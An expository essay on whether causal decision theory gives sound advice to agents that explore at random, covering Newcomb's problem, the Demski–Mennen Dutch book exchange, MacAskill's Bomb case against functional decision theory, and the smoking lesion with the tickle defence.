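# Judging causal decision theory by the advice it gives to agents that explore at random

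## Background: causal decision theory, random exploration and the dispute

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The main rival view, evidential decision theory (EDT), is that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value when the probabilities are conditional on the agent doing that act. An act's expected value under EDT therefore reflects what the act is evidence of as well as what it causes.

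The two views agree about most everyday choices. Studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, and an onlooker who learns that she studied becomes more confident that she passes. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but has no effect on it.

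Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which view is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call CDT probably the most popular variant of the idea that agents should maximise expected value. A narrower dispute began in 2020 over agents that occasionally act at random. Philosophers disagree about whether CDT gives such agents advice that is sure to cost them money, and whether that would count against CDT.

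### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a very good record forecast the choice. The million went into the closed box if the predictor expected one-boxing; otherwise the box was left empty. The agent knows all this, and nothing it does now can change what is in the boxes.

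| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two formulas express the disagreement. Write U for utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent (here, simply dollars), and E for expectation. For an act a:

edt(a) = E(U | a)

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a))

The first is the evidential expectation, the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it does a. The second is the causal expectation, where do(a) is an intervention from outside that brings about a and changes nothing else except a's effects.

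*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works the evidential side through for an agent that is 95% confident in the prediction. In dollars:

edt(one-box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

edt(two-box) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by a wide margin. For the causal expectation, the chance that the million is in the closed box must be the same whichever act the agent considers, because neither act affects it. Suppose the agent puts that chance at one half:

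cdt(one-box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

cdt(two-box) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000, and it would win by $1,000 at any other probability.

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the one-boxers got rich because there was more money in the boxes in front of them. They also imagine a friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants the agent to do well, and argue that she would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw.

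The figure of one half in the causal calculation depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If it is almost sure that it will two-box, it should also be almost sure that the predictor foresaw this, and its probability for the million falls to about 0.05. Then cdt(two-box) is about 51,000, the same as edt(two-box). CDT and EDT now disagree only about one-boxing, the act the agent hardly ever does, which has an expectation of about 50,000 under CDT and 950,000 under EDT.

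Even that comparison fails if the agent is certain that it will not one-box. The usual definition of a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so edt(a) is undefined when a has probability zero. An argument that compares cdt(a) with edt(a) therefore requires the agent to assign a nonzero probability to a.

CDT also comes in several versions. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper defined it using the probabilities of statements about what would happen if the agent were to do a. In 1981, David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Both versions recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formula cdt(a) is general enough to represent either version here.

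### Agents that explore at random

Many machine learning agents sometimes act at random, because an agent that always picks the option with the best record so far can get stuck on a worse one. For example, a machine might have two levers. Lever A pays $1 on every pull, while lever B pays $10 on a quarter of pulls and nothing on the rest, an average of $2.50. A learner that doesn't know this might try each lever once and then always pull the one with the better record. Three times in four, B pays nothing on its trial, so the learner pulls A forever and never gathers the evidence that would correct its low estimate of B.

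Researchers call this kind of task a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. UC Irvine's *Multi-Arm Bandit* slides describe a dilemma between exploiting, which means making the best decision on present information, and exploring, which means gathering more. For example, a diner exploits by going back to a favourite restaurant and explores by trying a new one.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2016) set out a simple remedy, the epsilon-greedy rule. The designer picks a small probability, epsilon. On each occasion, the agent does an act drawn at random from all those available with probability epsilon, and otherwise does the act with the highest estimated value. The random draw can also select that act, so with ten acts and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent does it 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time.

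On the two-lever machine, a learner with the same epsilon pulls lever B one time in twenty while A is the favourite. After enough pulls, its estimate of B approaches $2.50 and B becomes the favourite. The learner still pulls A one time in twenty, and each of those pulls earns $1.50 less on average than B would, so the rule then costs an average of seven and a half cents per pull.

In this dispute, an epsilon-exploring agent is one that does its preferred act most of the time and a randomly drawn act with small probability epsilon. The act it selects is its intended act. The exploration draw is the random event that determines whether the agent explores and which act it then does. It can replace the intended act with another. For example, an agent that faces Newcomb's problem with an epsilon of 0.02 and intends to take both boxes will one-box 1% of the time. Both acts have positive probability,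 so EDT assigns a value to each.

Strictly, CDT describes at most how this agent selects its intended act, not which act it ends up doing. An agent that followed CDT would always do an act with the highest causal expectation, whereas the exploring agent sometimes does an act that it ranks lower. Some exploration is compatible with CDT, since a learner with many pulls ahead may rightly expect that trying lever B now will improve its later choices. But the epsilon-greedy rule keeps drawing at random even on the last pull, when no later choices remain to improve, and even when one act is known to be terrible.

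### Dutch books

Critics charge that CDT's advice leads to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose the agent money whatever happens.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) illustrates this with the weather. Someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain today and 0.6 to no rain. That person should therefore consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer gets back $1 and loses 10 cents overall, whether or not it rains.

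Each price was acceptable by the buyer's own probabilities, but those probabilities add up to 1.1, and the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. This is why philosophers treat a Dutch book as a symptom of irrationality rather than bad luck. The bookmaker needs to know only the buyer's two probabilities, which the buyer also knows. A bookmaker who had seen tomorrow's weather report could win money from sensible people, but that would not be a Dutch book.

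An agent can trade the two weather tickets at the same time. In other Dutch books, which philosophers call diachronic, the trades happen at different times. An agent that buys a ticket for $2 and later sells it back for $1, having learned nothing in between, has wasted a dollar. If it was going to sell whatever happened, it should not have bought the ticket. The dispute about CDT concerns a diachronic Dutch book.

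### The exchange between Demski and Mennen

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted the argument online on 11 June 2020. He reposted it on 27 October, apparently because a software fault had kept it off the site's front page. Demski claims that if cdt(a) and edt(a) differ for an act a with positive probability, a bookmaker can turn the decision into a Dutch book against CDT. Shortly before the choice, the bookmaker sells the agent a small bet on a, then offers to buy it back for less as part of the choice. Demski concludes that causal and evidential expectations should agree, at least for acts that might happen, but he does not offer this as a case for EDT.

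The post replaced an earlier attempt, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and an example from the discussion of that attempt shows how accidents can create the gap. The commenter Diffractor imagined an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A hit from a cosmic ray can make the agent go right by mistake, and loses it a further 1,000. The ray is very unlikely and going right does not cause it, so cdt(right) is about −10. But if the agent otherwise always goes left, it goes right only when a ray has struck, so edt(right) is −1,010. In reply, Demski suggested a one-in-a-million chance of a ray and a one-in-a-billion chance of exploration, and said he was happy to assume that the agent explores. At those odds, a ray still causes nearly every trip to the right. If the agent instead explored to the right once in a hundred choices, nearly every trip to the right would happen without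 a ray, and edt(right) would be about −10.1. The size of the gap available to exploit therefore depends on how often the agent explores and what else can trigger the same act.

Oesterheld and Conitzer published a related argument. In their first scenario, an agent that follows CDT in a single choice loses money in expectation. Their second scenario extends this result to a diachronic Dutch book.

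By 2020 Demski was less inclined to rely on exploration. He thought that realistic agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that this uncertainty would usually give the possible acts positive probabilities without exploration. Alex Mennen, commenting on the revised post, doubted that it could. Mennen pointed out that CDT is a deterministic rule, so anyone who uses the argument has to explain why a CDT agent would have any chance of choosing a less favoured act, and that explanation might undermine the argument.

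Mennen's leading example was epsilon-exploration. Suppose the agent must do every act with some small probability and controls only which act gets the remaining probability. It will buy the bet on a. When it chooses, it will intend to do another act, b, and to sell the bet back as part of doing b. The bet pays nothing if the agent does b, so it loses no money by selling the bet in that case. If the random draw produces a instead, the agent still holds the bet, which it bought for that case. The agent's trades are sensible, and no bookmaker has a sure profit.

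Demski accepted that the exploring agent escapes the loss. He replied that CDT is a normative theory, which sets a standard for what agents should choose and does not describe how any particular agent works. Such a standard ought to apply to any agent, including one that explores. He argued that CDT advises the exploring agent to make the losing trades, and that the agent avoids the loss only because it does not follow this advice. He concluded that CDT is not a very good normative theory, at least for agents of this kind.

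Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on whether CDT is meant as a standard for judging choices or as a method of choosing. Demski's point applies only to CDT as a standard, and a flaw in the standard need not be a flaw in the method. A defender could also deny that CDT, even as a standard, has to provide advice for an agent built to depart from it. If it does, we need to specify what the advice is about. An exploring agent selects an intended act, but a random draw may then replace that act with another, so the agent may not be able to follow the instruction "sell the bet back if you do a".

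The agent's beliefs also matter. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who can read the agent's intentions but cannot foresee the random draw will usually have left the closed box empty for an agent that intends to take both boxes. One-boxing by accident is then no evidence that the box contains a million, so edt(one-box) drops to about 50,000, the same as cdt(one-box). If the predictor could also foresee the draw, the two values would stay far apart.

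It is also unsettled what counts as failure. A Dutch book requires a loss in every case, and Mennen objects that some cases involve no loss. A critic of CDT might answer that advice which loses money on average is bad enough. Since agents explore in order to learn, another question is whether an agent that faced the same choice thousands of times could go on believing that cdt(a) and edt(a) differ.

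## Decide what is being judged: a standard of choice or a method of choosing

"Decision theory" can mean a description of how agents choose, a standard for judging their choices, or a procedure for making choices. Demski's claim that CDT gives exploring agents bad advice is about a standard. Mennen's example is about an agent that loses no money by running a certain procedure. Both can be right, so whether CDT has failed depends on which of these it is.

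### Descriptions, standards and procedures

Social scientists have long used decision theory to approximate how people behave, as Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis. If such a model predicts that shoppers will buy the cheaper of two identical tins, and they keep buying the more expensive one, the model is wrong.

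If the theory is a standard, the shoppers are wrong. Philosophers usually treat CDT as a standard, by which a choice is rational only if no other available act has a higher causal expectation. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) insists that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, and that how to program an AI is a separate question.

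A procedure is a series of steps that turns information into an act. *Decision Theories* (2012), a primer for the online forum LessWrong, defines a decision theory as an algorithm for making decisions. One of its examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which can swim straight ahead or tumble at random into a new direction. It tumbles more often when food is getting scarcer or toxins are building up, and this is enough to bring it to food. We can ask how well this routine works, but it would be odd to ask whether it is the correct account of rational choice.

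When Demski told Mennen that CDT is a normative theory and not a descriptive one, he meant that CDT need not accurately describe the algorithm a particular agent runs, and he was not referring to human psychology. CDT does not accurately describe the exploring agent's algorithm, which includes a random draw.

An agent can meet CDT's standard without computing anything. Someone who always takes everything on offer will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends. An agent can also try to meet the standard and fail because it miscalculates. Suppose it applies the causal formula from the earlier example but misplaces a decimal point, so that it values two-boxing at $50,100 instead of $501,000. It then takes only the closed box, which it correctly values at $500,000.

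### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers drew this distinction in a debate about act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Critics objected that nobody could live by it, because applying it to real situations raised practical difficulties and even paradoxes. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) replied that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. If the account is correct, it remains correct even when nobody can calculate which act would produce the most wellbeing.

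Peter Railton developed the idea in a 1984 paper, *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He described a person who believes that the right act is the one with the best consequences but does not always deliberate in those terms. Someone who calculates the benefit of every visit to a spouse is likely to be a worse spouse and may do less good overall. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) names the separation of a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness after Railton and the earlier philosopher R. M. Hare. Hooker explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why people who judge acts by their consequences should nevertheless recommend deciding mostly by rules. They can teach children not to lie and still hold that a particular lie was right.

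In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill applies the distinction to decision theory and illustrates it with chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Good players use rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill adds that he does not use CDT or any of its rivals as a procedure for making decisions in his own life, because considering every possible act and every possible state of the world would take him years.

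On this view, CDT can be the right standard even if following it step by step is hopeless. But a philosopher who defends CDT this way can no longer recommend using it on the grounds that it is correct. She would need separate evidence that using it leads to good choices.

### Two habits of thought

Demski sees a point of friction between academic philosophers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People at MIRI and on LessWrong tend to treat an agent as an instance of a decision theory, so "a CDT agent" is a machine that runs the causal formula. In academic philosophy, a decision theory is a claim about what agents should do, and no agent has to run it or even be able to.

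MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between the researcher Nate Soares and an anonymous correspondent, illustrates MIRI's habit of evaluating CDT as an algorithm. Soares says he is always inclined to evaluate it this way, by asking what a machine would do if it followed the equation to the letter. The two discuss Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death has predicted which city a traveller will be in and is going there to meet her. She can stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. If she expects to stay, CDT favours Aleppo, but once she expects to leave, CDT favours Damascus. Soares and his correspondent agree that a machine running a simple version of CDT would loop forever or crash.

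Soares accepts that philosophers have repaired the procedure. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius each devised a version in which the agent searches for a stable state of belief before choosing. The loop would not have troubled someone who regards CDT purely as a standard, since a standard, unlike a program, does not have to finish running. But she would still have to explain which city it is rational for the traveller to choose.

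Demski wants to keep the standard separate from the procedure, and he draws a parallel with logical induction, a method from his own field for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logical induction consists of a criterion and an algorithm that meets it. The criterion is roughly that no bettor with limited computing power can win unlimited money from the probabilities while risking a limited amount. Other algorithms could meet it too, and if one of them is impossibly slow, that is a defect of the algorithm, not the criterion.

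He nevertheless thinks the MIRI habit has an advantage, because anyone who pictures the agent as a program has to consider what a program can know about its own output. An agent might have all of its own code and still not know what it will choose, just as a person who knows the rules of multiplication does not know 7,919 × 6,841 until she works it out. Demski calls this logical uncertainty. It matters to his case against CDT because the bookmaker can exploit an act only if the agent gives that act a positive probability.

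The academic habit has a different advantage, which is that it lets a critic fault a theory for its advice in situations that the theory's followers would never get into. Demski's example is a thought experiment from MacAskill's critique.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), a rival to CDT and EDT that Soares developed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to FDT, an agent should choose the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm, including any outside the agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast by simulating the agent, the simulation ran the same algorithm, so the agent should choose as if it were deciding for both. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

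*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of the theory, uses a calculator to explain the connection. Someone predicts that the calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42. The prediction and the answer match because both depend on the same function, addition, and neither causes the other.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, describes how this changes the question an agent asks. Under CDT, she considers what would happen if she chose A or B, while under FDT she considers what would happen if FDT recommended A or B. The second supposition also changes what other followers of FDT do and what anyone simulating them predicts.

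In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, but left it empty if she predicted Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left.

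FDT's advice depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a sensible agent could plan to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, and FDT would have no reason to recommend burning. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

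With that clarification, we can compare two dispositions before the prediction is made. Let L be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death:

expected cost of being disposed to take Left = L ÷ 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000

expected cost of being disposed to take Right ≈ $100

Being disposed to take Left is cheaper unless L is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But once the agent sees the bomb, Left costs L for certain and Right costs $100.

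MacAskill argues that only the second comparison matters to the choice. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act that brings the most utility. We can see this without a theory of expected value. In Bomb the agent is certain of both. The predictor is dead, the bomb is visible and nobody will ever make use of the agent's reputation, so the agent gains nothing by burning to death.

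A defender might object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that a similar principle could use near-certainty instead. Bentham's Bulldog adds that it doesn't matter how rare the case is. A standard of rational choice applies to whoever has to choose, however unlikely she was to face that choice.

Soares published his defence of FDT two years earlier, in April 2017, so he was not answering MacAskill. Demski set the two arguments against each other. In the MIRI exchange, Soares argues that people implement a decision theory to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. It therefore counts in a theory's favour if an agent running it cannot be in a bad situation that someone describes.

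In his example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do. If that happens, it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent is also told that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which makes what it was told true. A CDT agent sees that taking the $100 does not cause a ray to strike, so it takes the $100, and what it was told turns out to be false.

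Soares concludes that nobody can put a CDT agent in this situation, because the description of the situation is inconsistent with how the agent chooses. He counts this as a success for CDT and FDT and a failure for EDT.

The same reasoning supports taking Left in Bomb. An agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb there will almost never see one, because the predictor will almost always have foreseen this and put no bomb in Left. The agent therefore usually avoids both the bomb and the $100 fee. Soares wrote of similar problems that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". No agent ever finds itself in a contradictory world, but a predictor has to imagine how the agent would behave in situations that may turn out to be contradictory, and that imagined behaviour affects how the predictor treats the agent in reality.

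A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes makes this more appealing. The agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, whereas FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. That breaks Guaranteed Payoffs just as taking Left does, but agents who would leave the $1,000 nearly always find the million. Soares writes that he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes. Bomb has the same structure, except that it describes the rare agent for whom the prediction went wrong.

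The predictor in Bomb can make mistakes, so FDT makes the scene extremely unlikely but still possible. Soares allows for this when he says "very unlikely", and he notes that another of his problems, in which a predictor sends a blackmail letter, still works if the prediction is correct only 99% of the time. Demski has compared the objection from Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost the money, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. A defender of FDT would reply that the predictor would have expected an agent willing to pay to do so, and that such an agent nearly always pays.

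In reply to MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that whoever states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that arrangement as a whole. Under the arrangement in Bomb, a trillion trillion agents keep their $100 for every one who burns. MacAskill would reject Demski's requirement because it treats the agent's present choice as one part of a larger gamble that she no longer faces.

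The two sides cannot settle this by comparing payoffs. Soares and Yudkowsky claim that agents who follow FDT get more utility. MacAskill replies that each theory does best by its own measure of expected utility, and that the dispute is over which measure to use. He also suspects that Soares and Yudkowsky have mostly been looking for the best decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. If so, FDT is not really a rival to CDT and EDT.

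This is only partly fair to Soares. In the MIRI exchange he also treats FDT as a standard, and he accepts that the normatively correct theory might demand more willpower than people have. He evaluates theories as algorithms, then concludes that the rational acts are the ones the most successful algorithm recommends. MacAskill denies that the second step follows from the first. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection with a blackmail case. A predictor will threaten you only if he expects you to pay $100. It is better to be someone who would refuse, but once you have been threatened, paying $100 to save yourself from ruin may still be rational.

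*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a way to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. Everybody can agree that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. The essay treats FDT as a theory of which commitments to make and keep, even though keeping one may sometimes be irrational. An agent who has made the relevant commitment still burns in Bomb. But if we accept this proposal, both sides can agree that Right is the rational box, so they no longer disagree about the standard of rational choice in that case.

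### Which procedure to build

CDT can also be applied to the choice of how to design an agent. Suppose a designer is about to install a program in a machine that will face Newcomb's problem. The predictor, who is right 95% of the time, will inspect the program before filling the boxes. The program causes the prediction, so the causal expectation is $950,000 for installing a one-boxing program and $51,000 for installing a two-boxing program, the same figures that EDT gave for the acts themselves. Used as a standard for the designer's choice, CDT recommends building a machine that will one-box. When the machine later faces the boxes, CDT recommends that it two-box. These recommendations are consistent because the designer can affect the prediction and the machine no longer can.

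MacAskill generalises this into a view he calls global CDT, on which we can evaluate acts, characters and rules by their causal effects. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists can evaluate an act by its own consequences or by those of its motive or of a general rule. It may be rational to become a cooperative person even if cooperating on a particular occasion does not have the best effects. He thinks this view captures what is attractive about FDT without recommending that anyone burn to death.

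A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code would reach a similar conclusion. The *Decision Theories* primer points out that such an agent would change itself to do better against predictors but, oddly, would have no causal reason to protect itself against predictions that other agents had already made.

Soares thinks this limitation could be expensive. In a case he cites in the MIRI exchange, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that would cost the system and himself $150 million each, and the system can stop the virus by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Soares says a CDT system pays, even if it had a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtained its code. An FDT system refuses, so the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

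This is a reason not to build a CDT agent if such blackmailers are likely. It is a weaker reason to think that paying is irrational once the virus is loose, when $100 million will prevent $150 million of damage. Soares admits that no argument of this kind would persuade an agent that followed CDT. He offers the argument to people who have not yet decided which theory is correct.

MacAskill doubts that a designer should install any of these theories. The best procedure depends on which problems the agent will meet and how much computing power it has, so it will be messier than any of them. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, it would be foolish to build an agent that follows it. Rob Bensinger explains in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI was studying the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning,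 not because it was trying to make advanced AI systems "decision-theoretic".

Different evidence also counts for the designer's question. Barnett observes that when choosing what to program into an AI, we can legitimately dismiss a problem because the AI would never face it in practice. A theory of ideal rationality can't be defended that way. Bomb may therefore still be strong evidence about what is rational, but it is weak evidence about what to build, since no designer expects an AI to meet a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

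### What counts for or against causal decision theory

Evidence that matters under one reading of CDT may be irrelevant under another. If CDT is a procedure, its flaws include that its calculations take too long, that a simple version loops forever in Death in Damascus, and that CDT agents end up poorer in a world full of predictors. None of this shows that CDT is mistaken as a standard. The poverty of two-boxers would show that CDT is a mistaken standard only if the rational act had to be the one that the most profitable kind of agent would choose, which MacAskill denies.

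If CDT is a standard of choice, it should be judged by the acts it recommends, regardless of who is choosing or whether they know the theory. Bad advice to an agent that does not run CDT therefore counts against CDT as a standard, but not as a method of choosing, because the agent is not using that method.

Mennen's point that a deterministic CDT agent has no chance of choosing a less favoured act resembles Soares's point about the cosmic ray, because in both cases the description of the agent conflicts with the claim that it runs CDT. This is a reasonable defence of CDT as a method of choosing, although Demski would add that a real program may be unable to work out its own choice in advance. It fails as a defence of CDT as a standard of choice, for the same reason that a follower of FDT cannot answer MacAskill by saying that she would almost certainly never see the bomb.

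Demski's argument against CDT therefore relies on the same move that MacAskill makes against FDT. Anyone who dismisses Bomb because FDT's followers hardly ever reach it needs another reason for judging CDT by agents that do not follow CDT. Demski could appeal to his condition that we should be able to specify how agents predictably get into the situation. Exploration easily meets this condition, because an engineer can add a random draw to the agent's program. Agents like this already exist, whereas nobody has built the predictor in Bomb.

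Mennen's other point, that the exploring agent keeps its money, gives an engineer a reason to build one. But it does not vindicate CDT as a standard of choice if the agent keeps its money only by departing from CDT's advice. The engineer's decision to add exploration may be rational by CDT's standard, since it causes the agent to learn, even if some of the agent's random acts are not.

A defender of CDT could stop claiming that it is a standard of choice and present it only as a description of one kind of machine. Demski's criticism would then not apply, but CDT would no longer be a theory of what is rational, and two-boxers could not appeal to it to show that one-boxers choose badly. Most causal decision theorists want to keep CDT as a standard, so they have to show either that its advice to the exploring agent is sound or that it does not apply to an agent whose acts are partly outside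 its control.

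## Decide whether the theory must advise agents that do not follow it

The simplest way to defend CDT against Demski's argument is to say that CDT advises only ideally rational agents, and that an agent that sometimes acts at random is not ideally rational. But causal decision theorists took the opposite position in an older dispute over the smoking lesion, one of their best-known objections to EDT. Supporters of EDT replied that a rational agent who knew her own mind would choose correctly in that case, and David Lewis answered that decision theory should guide less rational agents too. A causal decision theorist who agrees with Lewis needs a reason for excluding agents that explore at random.

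### The smoking lesion

Suppose some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them want to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, even though smoking does not cause cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes cases like this as medical Newcomb problems, in which a disease and a habit have a common cause and neither causes the other. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, lists a version with a gene instead of a lesion among the well-known counterexamples to theories like EDT, and names it after the statistician R. A. Fisher.

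Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Of the 500 smokers, 370 have the lesion, compared with 130 of the 500 non-smokers. Smoking is worth 10 units of utility to the person choosing, and cancer costs her 100. If these figures are all she has to go on, her evidential expectations are:

edt(smoke) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

edt(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

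For the causal expectations, her chance of having the lesion is one half whatever she does:

cdt(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

cdt(abstain) = −0.5 × 100 = −50

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Most people agree with CDT, because abstaining would be evidence that the agent is healthy but would not make her healthier.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in an article of 1981 and a book of 1982 that EDT recommends smoking as well, if the agent knows her own mind. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and a person can notice a craving before she decides anything. We can divide the same 1,000 people by whether they have it:

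| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| No craving | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Among people with the craving, 80% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. Smokers have the lesion more often overall only because most of them have the craving. Once someone knows that she has it, her decision to smoke is no further evidence about the lesion:

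P(lesion | smoke and craving) = P(lesion | abstain and craving) = 0.8

Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the act from the lesion. The evidential expectations for a person who knows she has the craving are:

edt(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

edt(abstain) = −0.8 × 100 = −80

CDT gives the same two values, because it now also starts from an 80% chance of the lesion. Both theories recommend smoking.

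This is the tickle defence of EDT. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains that a tickle is a reliable signal of the underlying state, like a craving the agent can feel. Not every case comes with such a feeling, so Eells proposed a more general signal called a metatickle, which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person do something only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she already has whatever evidence her act could provide.

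The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Whatever the predictor detected in the agent must influence her choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these, taking only the closed box gives her no further evidence that it contains the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000.

Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, doubted that deliberation would always bring an agent to this point. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of the million if she one-boxes exceeds its probability if she two-boxes by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she would gain by two-boxing. Skyrms assumed that this gap is wide while she is undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent therefore leans towards one-boxing. As she grows more confident that she will one-box, the gap narrows to 0.001 and the two acts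 are tied. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and she would lean back towards it. She gets stuck, almost sure that she will one-box, while CDT forbids one-boxing.

Huttegger replies that a tie is a poor reason to stop thinking. In his model, the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations while the acts are tied. As she learns, the correlation between her act and the prediction weakens until two-boxing looks better, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. The model assumes that reflection removes this correlation, and Huttegger accepts that sometimes it won't. For example, she may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does.

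### Lewis on partly rational agents

In his 1981 reply to the tickle defence, *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he also wrote, in a passage Huttegger quotes, that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". We can still ask what a partly rational agent should choose, and whether his methods of deciding will lead him to choose it.

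Lewis described two ways in which such an agent could face a moderate Newcomb problem. The agent might be unable to tell exactly how strong his beliefs and desires are before he acts. For instance, someone who cannot tell whether a faint urge is the craving cannot rely on either of the first two rows of the table. Or something besides his beliefs and desires might influence his choices. Suppose the lesion also makes some people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, so that 50 of the 100 people with the lesion but no craving smoke, instead of 10. Among people without the craving, 56% of smokers would then have the lesion, compared with 12% of non-smokers, so smoking would be bad news even for someone who knew exactly what she wanted.

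The exploring agent resembles this second kind. An exploration draw affects what the agent does but is not one of its beliefs or desires. If the draw is correlated with something the agent cares about, as when a predictor can foresee the draw, the act remains evidence about that thing no matter how well the agent knows itself. Lewis was not writing about agents like this, but he gave no reason to exclude them.

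Huttegger thinks that Lewis set the wrong standard. Any normative theory is too demanding for some agents. CDT, for example, requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. To decide which theory is the better guide, philosophers should compare the best version of each, which for EDT includes the metatickle, and ask separately which agents can use them.

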